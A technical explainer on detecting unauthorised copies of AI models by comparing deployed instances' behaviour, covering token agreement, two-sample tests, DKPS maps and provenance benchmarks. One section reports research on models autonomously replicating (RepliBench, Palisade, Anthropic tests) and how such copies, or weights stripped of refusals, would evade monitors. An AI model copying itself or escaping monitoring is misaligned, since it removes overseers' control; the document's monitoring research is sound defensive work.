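# Detecting Unauthorised Forks of AI Models by Comparing the Behaviour of Deployed Instances

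## What an unauthorised fork is and why behaviour is used to look for one

An unauthorised fork of an AI model is a copy or derivative of that model, or of an agent built on it, that someone runs without the owner's permission. Programmers use "fork" for a project that splits off from another project's code, usually legitimately, and forks of AI models can also be authorised. Owners can rarely look inside a system that somebody else operates, so one proposal for finding unauthorised forks is to compare the outputs and actions of deployed systems and flag pairs that are suspiciously alike.

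Suppose a company sells an agent that handles insurance claims. A customer tries a rival's new agent and notices that it asks for documents in the same order, words its refusals almost identically and makes the same mistake about one filing deadline. The company can't inspect the model behind the rival's agent, but it can open an account and send the agent questions.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model continues a text. The prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools (such as a database search) and returns the results. Memory is whatever the system keeps from earlier sessions. An instance is one running deployment of the whole system, with its own prompt, tools, memory and operator.

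One prompt can start any number of instances, and they need not behave identically. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes a way to measure whether agents keep a stable identity. It starts N agents from a single defining prompt, with different random seeds or slight changes of wording, and scores how many describe themselves as expected. Anyone comparing the two insurance agents has to allow for the same variation, since the company's own agent will not always behave the same way.

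### How a fork can arise

The rival might have taken the company's weights, its prompt, or nothing at all. For weights, Cisco, the network-equipment maker, has published a definition called the Model Provenance Constitution. It treats two models as related if and only if a lineage links them, meaning a chain of steps that each derive one set of weights from another. Cisco lists nine mechanisms that can link models, including starting training from another model's saved weights, learning from another model's outputs, transforming the weights mechanically, and copying the files byte for byte.

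| Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Identity and reformatting | The same weights, perhaps in another file format |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the parent on a smaller, specialised set of data |
| Continued pretraining | Further training of the parent on a large body of text |
| Vocabulary-modified derivation | The parent's weights with a changed set of tokens, the word pieces that the model reads |
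| Knowledge distillation | Training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs |
| Structural modification | Removal or addition of parts, with some of the parent's weights kept |
| Quantisation and compression | Storage of the weights at lower numerical precision, or in less space |
| Adapter-based derivation | A small set of extra trained weights on top of the parent |
| Model merging | Combination of the weights of two or more models |

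Distillation differs from other kinds of unauthorised fork because it doesn't require any transfer of weights. A rival with an ordinary account can collect a model's answers and train on them, and developers have publicly accused competitors of doing so on a large scale. The definition of a fork is also least firm for distillation. Cisco concedes that pipelines for synthetic data (model-generated training text) blur the line between knowledge transfer and original training.

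Cisco's eight exclusions matter just as much when comparing behaviour. Cisco treats Open LLaMA and Llama-2 as independent because Open LLaMA's developers trained it from scratch, although the two models have the same architecture and tokenizer. It also treats Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B as independent, since they are different sizes within one family, and T5 and mT5, which share a name root but not a training run. Cisco does not accept a shared random seed, a design that two teams arrived at independently, coincidentally matching dimensions, a shared vocabulary or a shared training objective as evidence of descent. Some of these pairs could easily give similar answers. For example, two sizes of one model come from the same developer and much the same methods, so a comparison of their answers may well group them together, contrary to Cisco's definition.

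Cisco deliberately drew the boundary this narrowly, because counting any architectural or behavioural similarity as derivation would fill audits with false positives. In unclear cases, its rule is to label the pair independent. Cisco reasons that a wrong accusation does immediate harm, whereas manual review, a licensing audit or forensic work can still catch a missed link. That seems right for a company that has those other checks, but an owner who relies on behavioural monitoring alone has more reason to worry about missed links.

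The list also covers only weights. If the rival copied the insurance agent's prompt and tool settings and ran them on a different model, the two models would share no lineage, yet the agent would clearly be a copy. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) deals with this kind of cloning. "Fork" therefore has to be broader than Cisco's "provenance" and mean an instance that someone has made by copying or deriving from another model or agent, including the agent's configuration.

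### Similarity, lineage and authorisation

The insurance company has to find out whether the two agents are similar, whether they share lineage, and, if somebody copied something, whether the owner allowed it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Both agents may ask for documents in the same order because the same regulator prescribes it, and a heavily retrained copy may sound nothing like its parent. Shared lineage is also often public. Cisco uses the term "provenance entanglement" for the way current models inherit weights, teachers, synthetic data and tokenizers across companies and countries. It points to public documentation that identifies base weights from Alibaba's Qwen family in some of NVIDIA's Nemotron releases. If two firms each fine-tune the same open model, their models share an ancestor even though neither firm has copied the other.

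Documentation would be an easy way to settle a model's lineage, but Cisco warns that people can fake it on open model repositories and strip or change the metadata. The weights are better evidence. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares them directly, and according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it misclassified only four of 111 test pairs. All four involved an extreme change to the model's architecture or vocabulary. But the kit needs downloadable weights, and the insurance company has only the rival's answers. This lack of access is the main reason for looking at behaviour.

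The company would look for a fingerprint, which Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) define in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* as a distinctive and verifiable signature of a model. An owner can plant one before release, for instance by training the model to give a set reply to a secret input. An owner who planted nothing has to rely on the model's existing properties, for instance by recording its outputs on a fixed set of questions. These questions are called probes, and the stored results for the known model are the reference. Xu and colleagues require, among other things, that a fingerprint be reliable, meaning that unrelated models should not produce similar signatures. Testing reliability requires control models, which the tester knows to be unrelated, to show how much resemblance arises without copying.

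Even if the fingerprint works perfectly and proves that the rival runs the company's model, it doesn't show whether the rival has permission to do so. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that run on company machines without approval, offers a relevant argument. It divides what an observer can record about a program $p$ into behaviour, $\beta(p)$, such as command patterns and the timing of connections, and identity, $\iota(p)$, which is the software running and the remote services it contacts. Programs $a$ and $b$ are "behavioural twins" when $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. Any detector $f$ that depends on $\beta$ alone must therefore give $f(a) = f(b)$. If $a$ is an agent and $b$ is ordinary automation, the detector either misses $a$ or wrongly flags $b$.

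The original argument can be answered, because agents and automation do differ in behaviour if one measures finely enough, for example in how quickly a command follows the end of a model's response. That answer mostly fails when the question is whether an instance is permitted rather than what it is. A paying licensee and a thief can run the same weights with the same prompt on the same kind of machine. No finer measurement of their answers will tell them apart, since the difference is that the licensee has a contract. To decide whether a fork is unauthorised, somebody has to consult a record of who may run what.

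### Monitoring tasks and error measures

The insurance company is trying to solve a verification problem, because it has one suspect and one reference and wants to know whether they match. In an identification problem, an investigator has one unknown system and looks for the best match in a list of known models. Cisco's *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit* has a mode for each, "compare" for a pair and "scan" for a search of its database, though both use weights rather than behaviour.

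All-pairs monitoring compares every instance in a population with every other, without a prior suspicion. This takes much more work than verification, because a population of $n$ instances contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 instances. The results are also harder to interpret than in verification, where the company knows which agent is its own. A flagged pair in a large population could mean that A copied B, that B copied A, or that both built on some third model, and a similarity score is the same in either direction. Most of the published evidence comes from verification. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, for instance, measures whether one suspect's outputs lie closer to a reference than to a baseline from unrelated prompts. An all-pairs monitor would need a suitable baseline for every pair.

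A few standard measures describe how well any of these methods does. Imagine a test on 1,000 pairs, of which 100 really are forks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not forks | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of true forks that the method flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent pairs that the method flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. All three depend on the similarity score at which the tester raises a flag. A stricter threshold would normally flag fewer innocent pairs, but also fewer true forks.

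AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fork has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen innocent pair. The test above allows 90,000 such comparisons, and with an AUC of 0.95 the fork would score higher in 85,500 of them. Guessing gives 0.5. A good AUC shows that the scores rank pairs well, but an owner about to accuse a rival needs precision, which also depends on how common forks are. In the table, one pair in ten is a fork. Among all pairs in a large population, the share would probably be far smaller, and precision would drop with it even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

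### Why owners want to find forks

A fork is most plainly unauthorised when the model's weights were stolen or leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal model from an early-access programme, and that an employee of a partner company had made it public. Xu and colleagues also cite a licence breach from the same year, in which the team behind Llama3-V derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, then withdrew it after public scrutiny. The team was allowed to have a copy of the parent model, which was openly available, but permission often comes with conditions, and a legitimate fork can become unauthorised if its operator breaks one.

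Besides protecting their property, owners look for forks because a copy can lose the original's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into open-weight models. Whoever runs such a model can also switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot patch weaknesses in weights it no longer hosts. A developer whose weights were stolen would be in the same position.

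Finally, a model might copy itself without a human doing it. AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from spring 2025, breaks autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running out of human control. It tests them separately, in a sandbox, with 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families, when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Every model failed a simulation of the identity checks that banks run.

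The newest RepliBench figures are in AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautioned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. The list of posts on AISI's website had no later RepliBench results as of 26 October 2026.

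Those numbers are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. In experiments at Anthropic, described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), small models managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Stronger models, from the open-weight GLM-5.2 upwards, completed the whole sequence, though again only in simplified tests.

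Such copies would be hard for a behavioural monitor to detect. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the leading commercial models replicated Qwen's weights rather than their own, and the new copy also received the agent's harness and prompt. A fingerprint of the parent model's answers could easily miss such a fork, because it keeps the agent's configuration but runs on a different model. The monitor may also have no way to question the copy. The insurance company's rival has a public web page that takes questions, but a copy running on a hijacked television box need not respond to anyone's probes.

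## How behavioural similarity is defined and measured

To judge whether a rival's agent is suspiciously similar to its own, an insurance company has to turn the two agents' answers into a number. The measures for doing this differ mainly in how much of the agents' output they use. Token agreement compares only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. Embedding distances compare the approximate meaning of whole answers, and two-sample tests compare the full spread of answers each agent gives when asked the same question many times.

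### Token agreement

The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which two models produce the same next token. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ prompts to models $f$ and $g$ and compute

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left(f(x^j)=g(x^j)\right)$$

Here $x^j$ is the $j$-th prompt, $f(x^j)$ is the most likely first token of $f$'s response to it, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the two models' tokens match and 0 when they don't. Two models that agree on 300 of 1,000 prompts have $\mu = 0.3$. If a service picks tokens partly at random, as many do, the tester can repeat each prompt and take the most frequent first token.

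The prompts must have no obvious continuation. Almost any model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is not evidence of shared descent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore use short random sequences.

No fixed value of $\mu$ separates forks from unrelated models. Heavy fine-tuning lowers a fork's agreement with its parent, and unrelated models agree on some prompts by coincidence. Nikolić and colleagues instead check whether the suspect agrees with the reference significantly more often than with any of several control models. Suppose the suspect matches the reference on 30% of prompts and the closest control on 22%. With 1,000 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are above 4 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

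Token agreement suits a tester who can send raw text to a model, which the insurance company can't do. The rival's agent runs its model with a prompt and a harness, and it may open every answer with the same polite formula regardless of which model it uses. The company would do better to compare whole answers.

### Distances between embedded answers

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is the straight-line distance between their lists. "Please send us the police report" and "We need a copy of the police report" share few words in the same positions, but their embeddings should be close together.

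This tolerance is useful when a fork has a new tone, but it can also hide the best evidence. If both insurance agents give the same wrong filing deadline, the shared error may be a single digit in a long paragraph and may barely change the paragraph's embedding. The distance also describes only the two answers compared. Most deployed models vary their wording between runs, so this distance mixes differences between the models with the randomness of each.

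### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test accounts for randomness by collecting many answers from each of two sources and calculating how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built such a test in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that sell access to an open-weight model serve the model they advertise.

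Their test needs a score $k$ for the likeness of two answers. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and it counts only pairs of answers to the same prompt. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sources, the distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

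The first two terms are the average similarity between two answers from the same source, and the last uses the average similarity between answers from different sources. Suppose two answers from $P$ match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from $Q$. If an answer from $P$ and an answer from $Q$ also match at 20 on average, the distance is $20 + 20 - 2 \times 20 = 0$. If they match at only 12, the distance is 16 (before the scores are put on a common scale). To judge whether 16 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and count how often a random split gives a distance at least that large.

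Gao and colleagues first tried the test on pairs they knew were different, such as a model and its quantised or watermarked version. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected the difference in a median of 77.4% of trials. In the summer of 2024, they ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published.

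Detecting a fork, however, requires evidence that two models are the same, and this test provides evidence that they differ. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A lightly fine-tuned fork would therefore count as "different", and so would a copy with a new prompt. Finding no difference proves little too, because a test can miss a difference when it has too few answers or the wrong prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, applies the same test to three of them and warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the samples evaluated.

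The company can learn more from the size of the distance than from the verdict. Gao and colleagues estimated the distance for all pairs among 13 models, and models from one family mostly clustered together. This suggests that behaviour can reflect common origins, but the clusters also joined models of different sizes, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, which are independent models under Cisco's definition. Models with a common origin can also be as far apart as unrelated ones. The service that Perplexity sold as Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's weights, about the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

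### The Data Kernel Perspective Space

The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) combines embeddings with repeated answers and applies them to a whole collection of models, so it is the closest of these methods to all-pairs monitoring. Hayden Helm of the company Helivan, Carey Priebe of Johns Hopkins University and several co-authors developed it. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with five steps.

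1. Send the same $m$ probes to each of $n$ models, and collect $r$ independent answers to every probe.
2. Convert each answer into a vector of $p$ numbers with an embedding model.
3. Average the $r$ vectors for each probe. Model $i$ now has a table $\bar{X}_i$ with $m$ rows, one per probe, and $p$ columns.
4. For each pair of models, compute the distance
$$D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left\|\bar{X}_i-\bar{X}_{i'}\right\|_F$$
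The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, $D$ is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' average answers per probe.
5. Turn the $n \times n$ table of distances into a map by multidimensional scaling, which gives each model a position in a space of $d$ dimensions such that distances on the map match $D$ as closely as possible.

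The last step is like drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. The classical method squares every entry of $D$, subtracts row and column averages by computing $B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HD^{\circ 2}H$ with $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, and multiplies each of the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $B$ by the square root of its eigenvalue. The rows of the resulting matrix are the models' coordinates. These coordinates have no meaning of their own, since rotating or shifting the whole map changes them without changing any distance.

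Take three invented agents, two probes and an embedding with only two numbers.

| Agent | Average answer to probe 1 | Average answer to probe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A and B differ by (0.1, −0.1) on the first probe and (−0.1, 0.1) on the second. The squares of these differences add up to 0.04. The square root is 0.2, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.14. The same calculation gives 1.41 for A and C, and 1.27 for B and C. Because 0.14 and 1.27 add up to 1.41, the map needs only one dimension, with A at 0, B at 0.14 and C at 1.41.

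So A and B answer these two probes in nearly the same way, on average, while C answers each probe the way A answers the other. The distance of 0.14 between A and B doesn't show that either derives from the other, and the company can't call it small until it has used control models to measure how close unrelated agents come on the same two probes. C could still be a fork of A, because it may run A's weights under a prompt that changes its answers.

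An experiment with real models shows that a prompt can strongly affect an instance's position on the map. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) made 550 variants of one Llama-2 model by adding a sentence before every question, with a different sentence for each variant. Half of the sentences concerned the statistician Ronald Fisher's scientific work and half his support for eugenics. After 100 questions about Fisher, the first dimension of the map separated the two groups of variants, even though all 550 had identical weights. Distance in DKPS therefore reflects how the whole instance behaves on the chosen probes, and a monitor that treated it as a measure of shared weights would be wrong in cases like this.

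### Different scales for the same distance

Published DKPS distances are not always comparable, because papers scale $D$ differently. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm by $m$ rather than $\sqrt{m}$, and so does *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026). A version for tracking agents over time does not divide the norm. The three conventions give the following distances for the invented agents.

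| Scaling | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Norm divided by $\sqrt{m}$ | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Norm divided by $m$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Norm without division | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The choice between dividing the norm by $\sqrt{m}$ and dividing it by $m$, where $m$ is the number of probes, is harmless within one study because it scales all distances equally. It matters when someone applies a threshold from one study to another or changes the number of probes. If two models differ by about the same amount on every probe, the norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ then keeps the distance steady, while dividing by $m$ makes the models look more alike as probes are added. An owner who sets an alarm at a fixed distance should divide by $\sqrt{m}$.

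### What the theorems guarantee

The tester can only estimate a model's true average answer by averaging $r$ samples. The theorems about DKPS concern how much the map built from these estimates can differ from the map that unlimited samples would produce.

Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, proved that the error vanishes in the limit. For a fixed set of models and probes, distances on the sample map approach the true ones as $r$ grows (strictly, along a subsequence of values of $r$). If the number of probes grows too, the theorem needs further conditions. The true distances must settle down to a limit, and the models' randomness must be small compared with the number of repeats:

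$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_{ij} \to 0 \quad\text{for every model } i$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the total variance of model $i$'s embedded answers to probe $j$. When the number of models grows as well, the proof also assumes that the models correspond to points on a smooth, bounded surface.

A limit theorem doesn't tell a tester how many answers to buy. The 2026 paper by Acharyya and colleagues does, at least roughly, with a bound for finite samples. With high probability, and after the best rotation of the sample map, the total error is at most a constant times

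$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\lambda_d|}}\left(\frac{c\,n}{\sqrt{mr}}+\frac{\Gamma}{r}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a ceiling on the variances $\gamma_{ij}$, $c$ collects several constants, and $\lambda_d$ is the eigenvalue of the map's weakest dimension, a measure of how much real difference between models that dimension carries. The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The averaged answers are bounded and light-tailed, so that extreme values are rare.
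- No model's answers vary by more than $\Gamma$.
- The true map has a fixed number of dimensions $d$, however many models join it.
- The term in large brackets is less than half of $|\lambda_d|$, so that the signal outweighs the noise.

The first two assumptions seem mild for embedded text, but the third and fourth are harder to check in a real population. Acharyya and colleagues show that $\lambda_d$ grows quickly enough if the models fall into a limited number of groups, where each group makes up a fixed share of the population and all models in a group have the same average answers. They compare this to a few pretrained models with many fine-tuned descendants. But fine-tuning normally changes a model's average answers at least a little, so a real family of forks would meet the condition only approximately.

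For a fixed number of probes, the bound requires the number of answers per instance and probe, $r$, to grow faster than the square of the number of instances, $n^2$. In one of the paper's experiments, with 20 variants of a small Google model and two questions, this meant about 3,800 answers per variant and question. With that rate of growth, monitoring 1,000 instances would be impractical. However, the requirement applies to the error of the whole map. The sampling error in one entry of $D$ depends only on the answers of the two instances involved, so a monitor that compares all pairs could read distances directly from $D$ instead of the map. This would also avoid a distortion, since the map places two instances at the same point if they differ only in a dimension it leaves out.

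The bound gives a simple test of whether two models share a position. If every estimated position is accurate to within $\kappa$, two models that appear more than $2\kappa$ apart must have different true positions. Models that appear closer than that may still differ by an amount too small for the test to detect. Even having exactly the same position would only mean that two models give the same average answers to the chosen probes.

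### Averages and the choice of probes

Averaging discards information. Suppose one agent always gives a hedged answer at (0.5, 0.5), and another gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Their averages are the same, so $D$ is zero, even though the agents are easy to tell apart. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) replaces the distance between averages with a distance between whole distributions, such as the energy distance. Like MMD, the energy distance compares the differences between two models' answers with the differences among each model's own answers, and it is above zero for the two agents in the example.

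The same paper explains why some probes separate models and others don't. Helm and colleagues write the squared distance between models $f$ and $f'$ on probe $q$ as a sum over directions in which models can differ:

$$d^2(q; f,f') = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

The factor $\phi_\ell$ measures how much the two models differ in direction $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell(q)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the probe reveals that difference. A probe with $\alpha_\ell(q) = 0$ in every direction makes all models look the same. For the insurance company, a question about the capital of France would be close to such a probe.

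If a random probe has probability $\rho_\ell$ of being useless for direction $\ell$, then $m$ random probes all miss that direction with probability $\rho_\ell^m$, which shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Suppose only one direction matters and the tester accepts a 5% risk that classification based on the resulting map is no better than guessing. By Helm and colleagues' formula, 6 probes are then enough if half of all probes are useless, and 36 if nine in ten are. This assumes the tester has a sufficiently large set of models whose class is already known.

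One test of the idea used 100 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, half of which had seen questions about politics in training. Probes about politics identified those models most accurately, and probes on topics absent from all the training data did worst, though still better than chance. An owner looking for forks rarely has 50 known forks to learn from. Probes should target unusual behaviour in the owner's agent, such as its error about the filing deadline, because agreement on easy questions makes every pair look more similar.

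### An instance's own variation

Two copies of the same agent, started side by side, will not be at distance zero in a finite test. If each agent's answers to a probe have variance $\gamma$ and the tester collects $r$ answers per probe, the expected squared distance between the copies is $2\gamma/r$, which the 2024 theorem requires to approach zero. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.02 for the invented agents. With one answer per probe, two copies of A are typically about 0.20 apart, and A and B about 0.24, so the tester can barely distinguish a pair of copies from A and B. With 25 answers per probe, the distances are about 0.04 and 0.15. The tester can then conclude that B is not an exact duplicate of A, but B may still be a modified copy.

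For this reason a tester should measure how much each instance's own answers vary before comparing it with others. Asking a question repeatedly in the same words captures only part of that variation. *Agent Identity Evals* also proposes a consistency score, the share of pairs of answers that stay within a set distance of each other when the tester rephrases the question, and a persistence score for an agent restarted in later sessions. In its experiments, agents' descriptions of themselves drifted from their initial descriptions as a conversation went on. Comparing a fresh instance with one that has been talking for an hour could pick up that drift and fail to show that the two are related.

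The persistence score can't be used directly as a baseline for fork detection, because its formula divides each change by the largest change seen in the same agent. An agent that hardly varies can therefore get the same score as one that varies a lot. A monitor needs the distances before this division, in the same units as the distances between instances.

### Probes and passive logs

Monitoring can also be passive, with an observer comparing logs of whatever customers happened to ask, but this can mislead if the observer pools the answers without regard to the questions. Suppose the invented agents A and C each answer both probes equally often. Both then average (0.5, 0.5), so their pooled logs look identical even though they disagree on every question. If instead an exact copy of A serves customers who ask only the second question, while A's own customers ask only the first, the averages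 are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for the copy, as far apart as A and C were when the tester chose the questions.

Logs that record the questions are better, but two agents with different customers may have few questions in common. The test by Gao and colleagues compares only answers to the same prompt, so it could not be used on logs that share no prompts. An observer could match similar questions instead, but the result would then also reflect differences in wording, conversation history and customers. Records of an agent's actions, such as its tool calls, may be more informative than its replies, although they too depend on the task.

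Probing also has drawbacks. It requires access to the instance, the operator may notice it, and earlier probes may change how an agent with memory answers later ones. However, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of instances. With 100 probes repeated 25 times each, 1,000 instances would produce 2.5 million answers, which could be reused for all 499,500 pairwise comparisons.

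### Tracking a population over time

Deployed agents change as their operators update them and as they gather new information. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) tracks these changes by placing every agent at every date on a joint map, using the unscaled distance. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents from one small Mistral model, gave each access to the tweets of a different member of the US Congress, and questioned them at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. The table of distances for one set of questions therefore has 1,386 rows, one for each agent at each date.

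One test of whether an agent has changed between two dates pools its answers from both, shuffles them at random and recomputes the distance many times. The recomputed distances show how far the agent would appear to move through its own randomness alone. On questions about public health, the largest shifts clustered around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On questions about candy and chocolate, used as a control, the shifts followed no such pattern. The timing hardly depended on which of four embedding models was used. In simulations, the test raised false alarms for 5–10% of unchanged agents, against a target of 5%. A variant that splits the answers into separate subsets roughly met the target but detected somewhat fewer real changes.

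Bridgeford and Helm note that the method detects a change in behaviour but not its cause, which could be the base model, the data, the tools or the environment. The method also treats each question independently, so it would need to be extended for agents that hold multi-turn conversations.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reduces the whole population to one point per date. The method measures how much the distribution of agents on the map differs between dates, applies multidimensional scaling again, and raises an alarm when the latest value is more than $k$ standard deviations from the average of a past period. In a simulation with five agents that learned from one another, limits fixed at the start produced repeated alarms as the agents took in new facts. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps mostly prevented these alarms, but such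 limits also adapt to a harmful change if it is slow enough.

Both methods compare a population with its own past, so an unauthorised copy that always behaves like its parent would trigger neither. A licensed agent that receives a new database could well trigger the first method, and also the second if it shifted the population enough. An alarm from a control chart applies to the whole population, so the owner would still have to find out which instances had changed and compare them pair by pair.

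## Tests on models whose lineage is known

Many people who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face state which model they started from. Researchers can use this information to compare similarity scores for real forks with those for unrelated models, and to test whether they can identify related models from outputs alone.

### Agreement beyond every control

Nikolić and colleagues had five popular language models write their prompts, which are incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". For a suspect $g$ and an alleged parent $f$, they computed the token agreement $\mu$, and they computed the same share $\mu_i$ for $g$ and each of $m$ control models. Each control then gets its own hypothesis test:

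$$H_0^i:\ \mu \le \mu_i \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1^i:\ \mu > \mu_i$$

A z-test for the difference between two proportions gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the suspect really agreed equally often with both models. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which requires

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}\quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,m$$

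with $\alpha = 0.05$. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05. If even one comparison fails, the tester doesn't call the suspect a derivative. The correction is stricter than it needs to be, since a tester who demands success in every comparison already runs at most a 5% risk of a false verdict through bad luck with the prompts.

Suppose the insurance company could send 1,000 such prompts straight to the rival's model. The rival's model agrees with the company's on 62% of them and with the closest of ten controls on 41%. The average of the two shares is 0.515, so

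$$z = \frac{0.62-0.41}{\sqrt{0.515\times 0.485\times\left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}} = \frac{0.21}{0.0224} \approx 9.4$$

This gives a p-value of about $3\times 10^{-21}$. The other nine controls agree with the suspect less often, so their p-values are even smaller, and the suspect passes every comparison.

The formula treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but every model answered the same 1,000. Some prompts are easy, and the suspect matches both the parent and the control on them. Such prompts say nothing about which of the two is closer. If there are 350 of them, the suspect matches only the parent on 270 prompts and only the control on 60, and a paired test gives

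$$z = \frac{270-60}{\sqrt{270+60}} \approx 11.6$$

With only 100 joint matches, the counts would be 520 and 310, and $z$ would fall to 7.3. So shared prompts can make the evidence stronger or weaker than the simple formula suggests. The difference hardly matters here, but it can change the result in a close case. If the suspect agreed with the parent on 44% of prompts rather than 62%, the simple formula would give a $z$ of 1.4, which is not significant, while the paired test, again with 350 joint matches, would give a significant 2.4.

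Neither calculation gives the probability that the rival copied anything. The p-value accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, and a model that wasn't included as a control might agree with the suspect as often as the alleged parent does. Nikolić and colleagues accept that they can't bound this kind of error mathematically, so they measured it on two benchmarks.

The first, Bench-A, has ten well-known pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and ten fine-tuned derivatives of each. The second, Bench-B, has 57 pretrained models below 1 billion parameters and 531 suspects, of which 383 descend from one of the 57 and 148 have no known parent. Its labels are less certain because the researchers inferred the parent from model names, descriptions or similar weights when uploaders hadn't named one. In both benchmarks the tester didn't know which parent to look for, so the method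 picked the pretrained model that agreed most with the suspect, then checked whether that model's lead over all the others was significant.

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% on Bench-A and 82% on Bench-B. Nikolić and colleagues summarise their results as 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall. More prompts could not have raised recall much, because the method can only identify the most similar model as the parent, and the true parent was the most similar model for only 93% of the derivatives in Bench-A and 89% in Bench-B.

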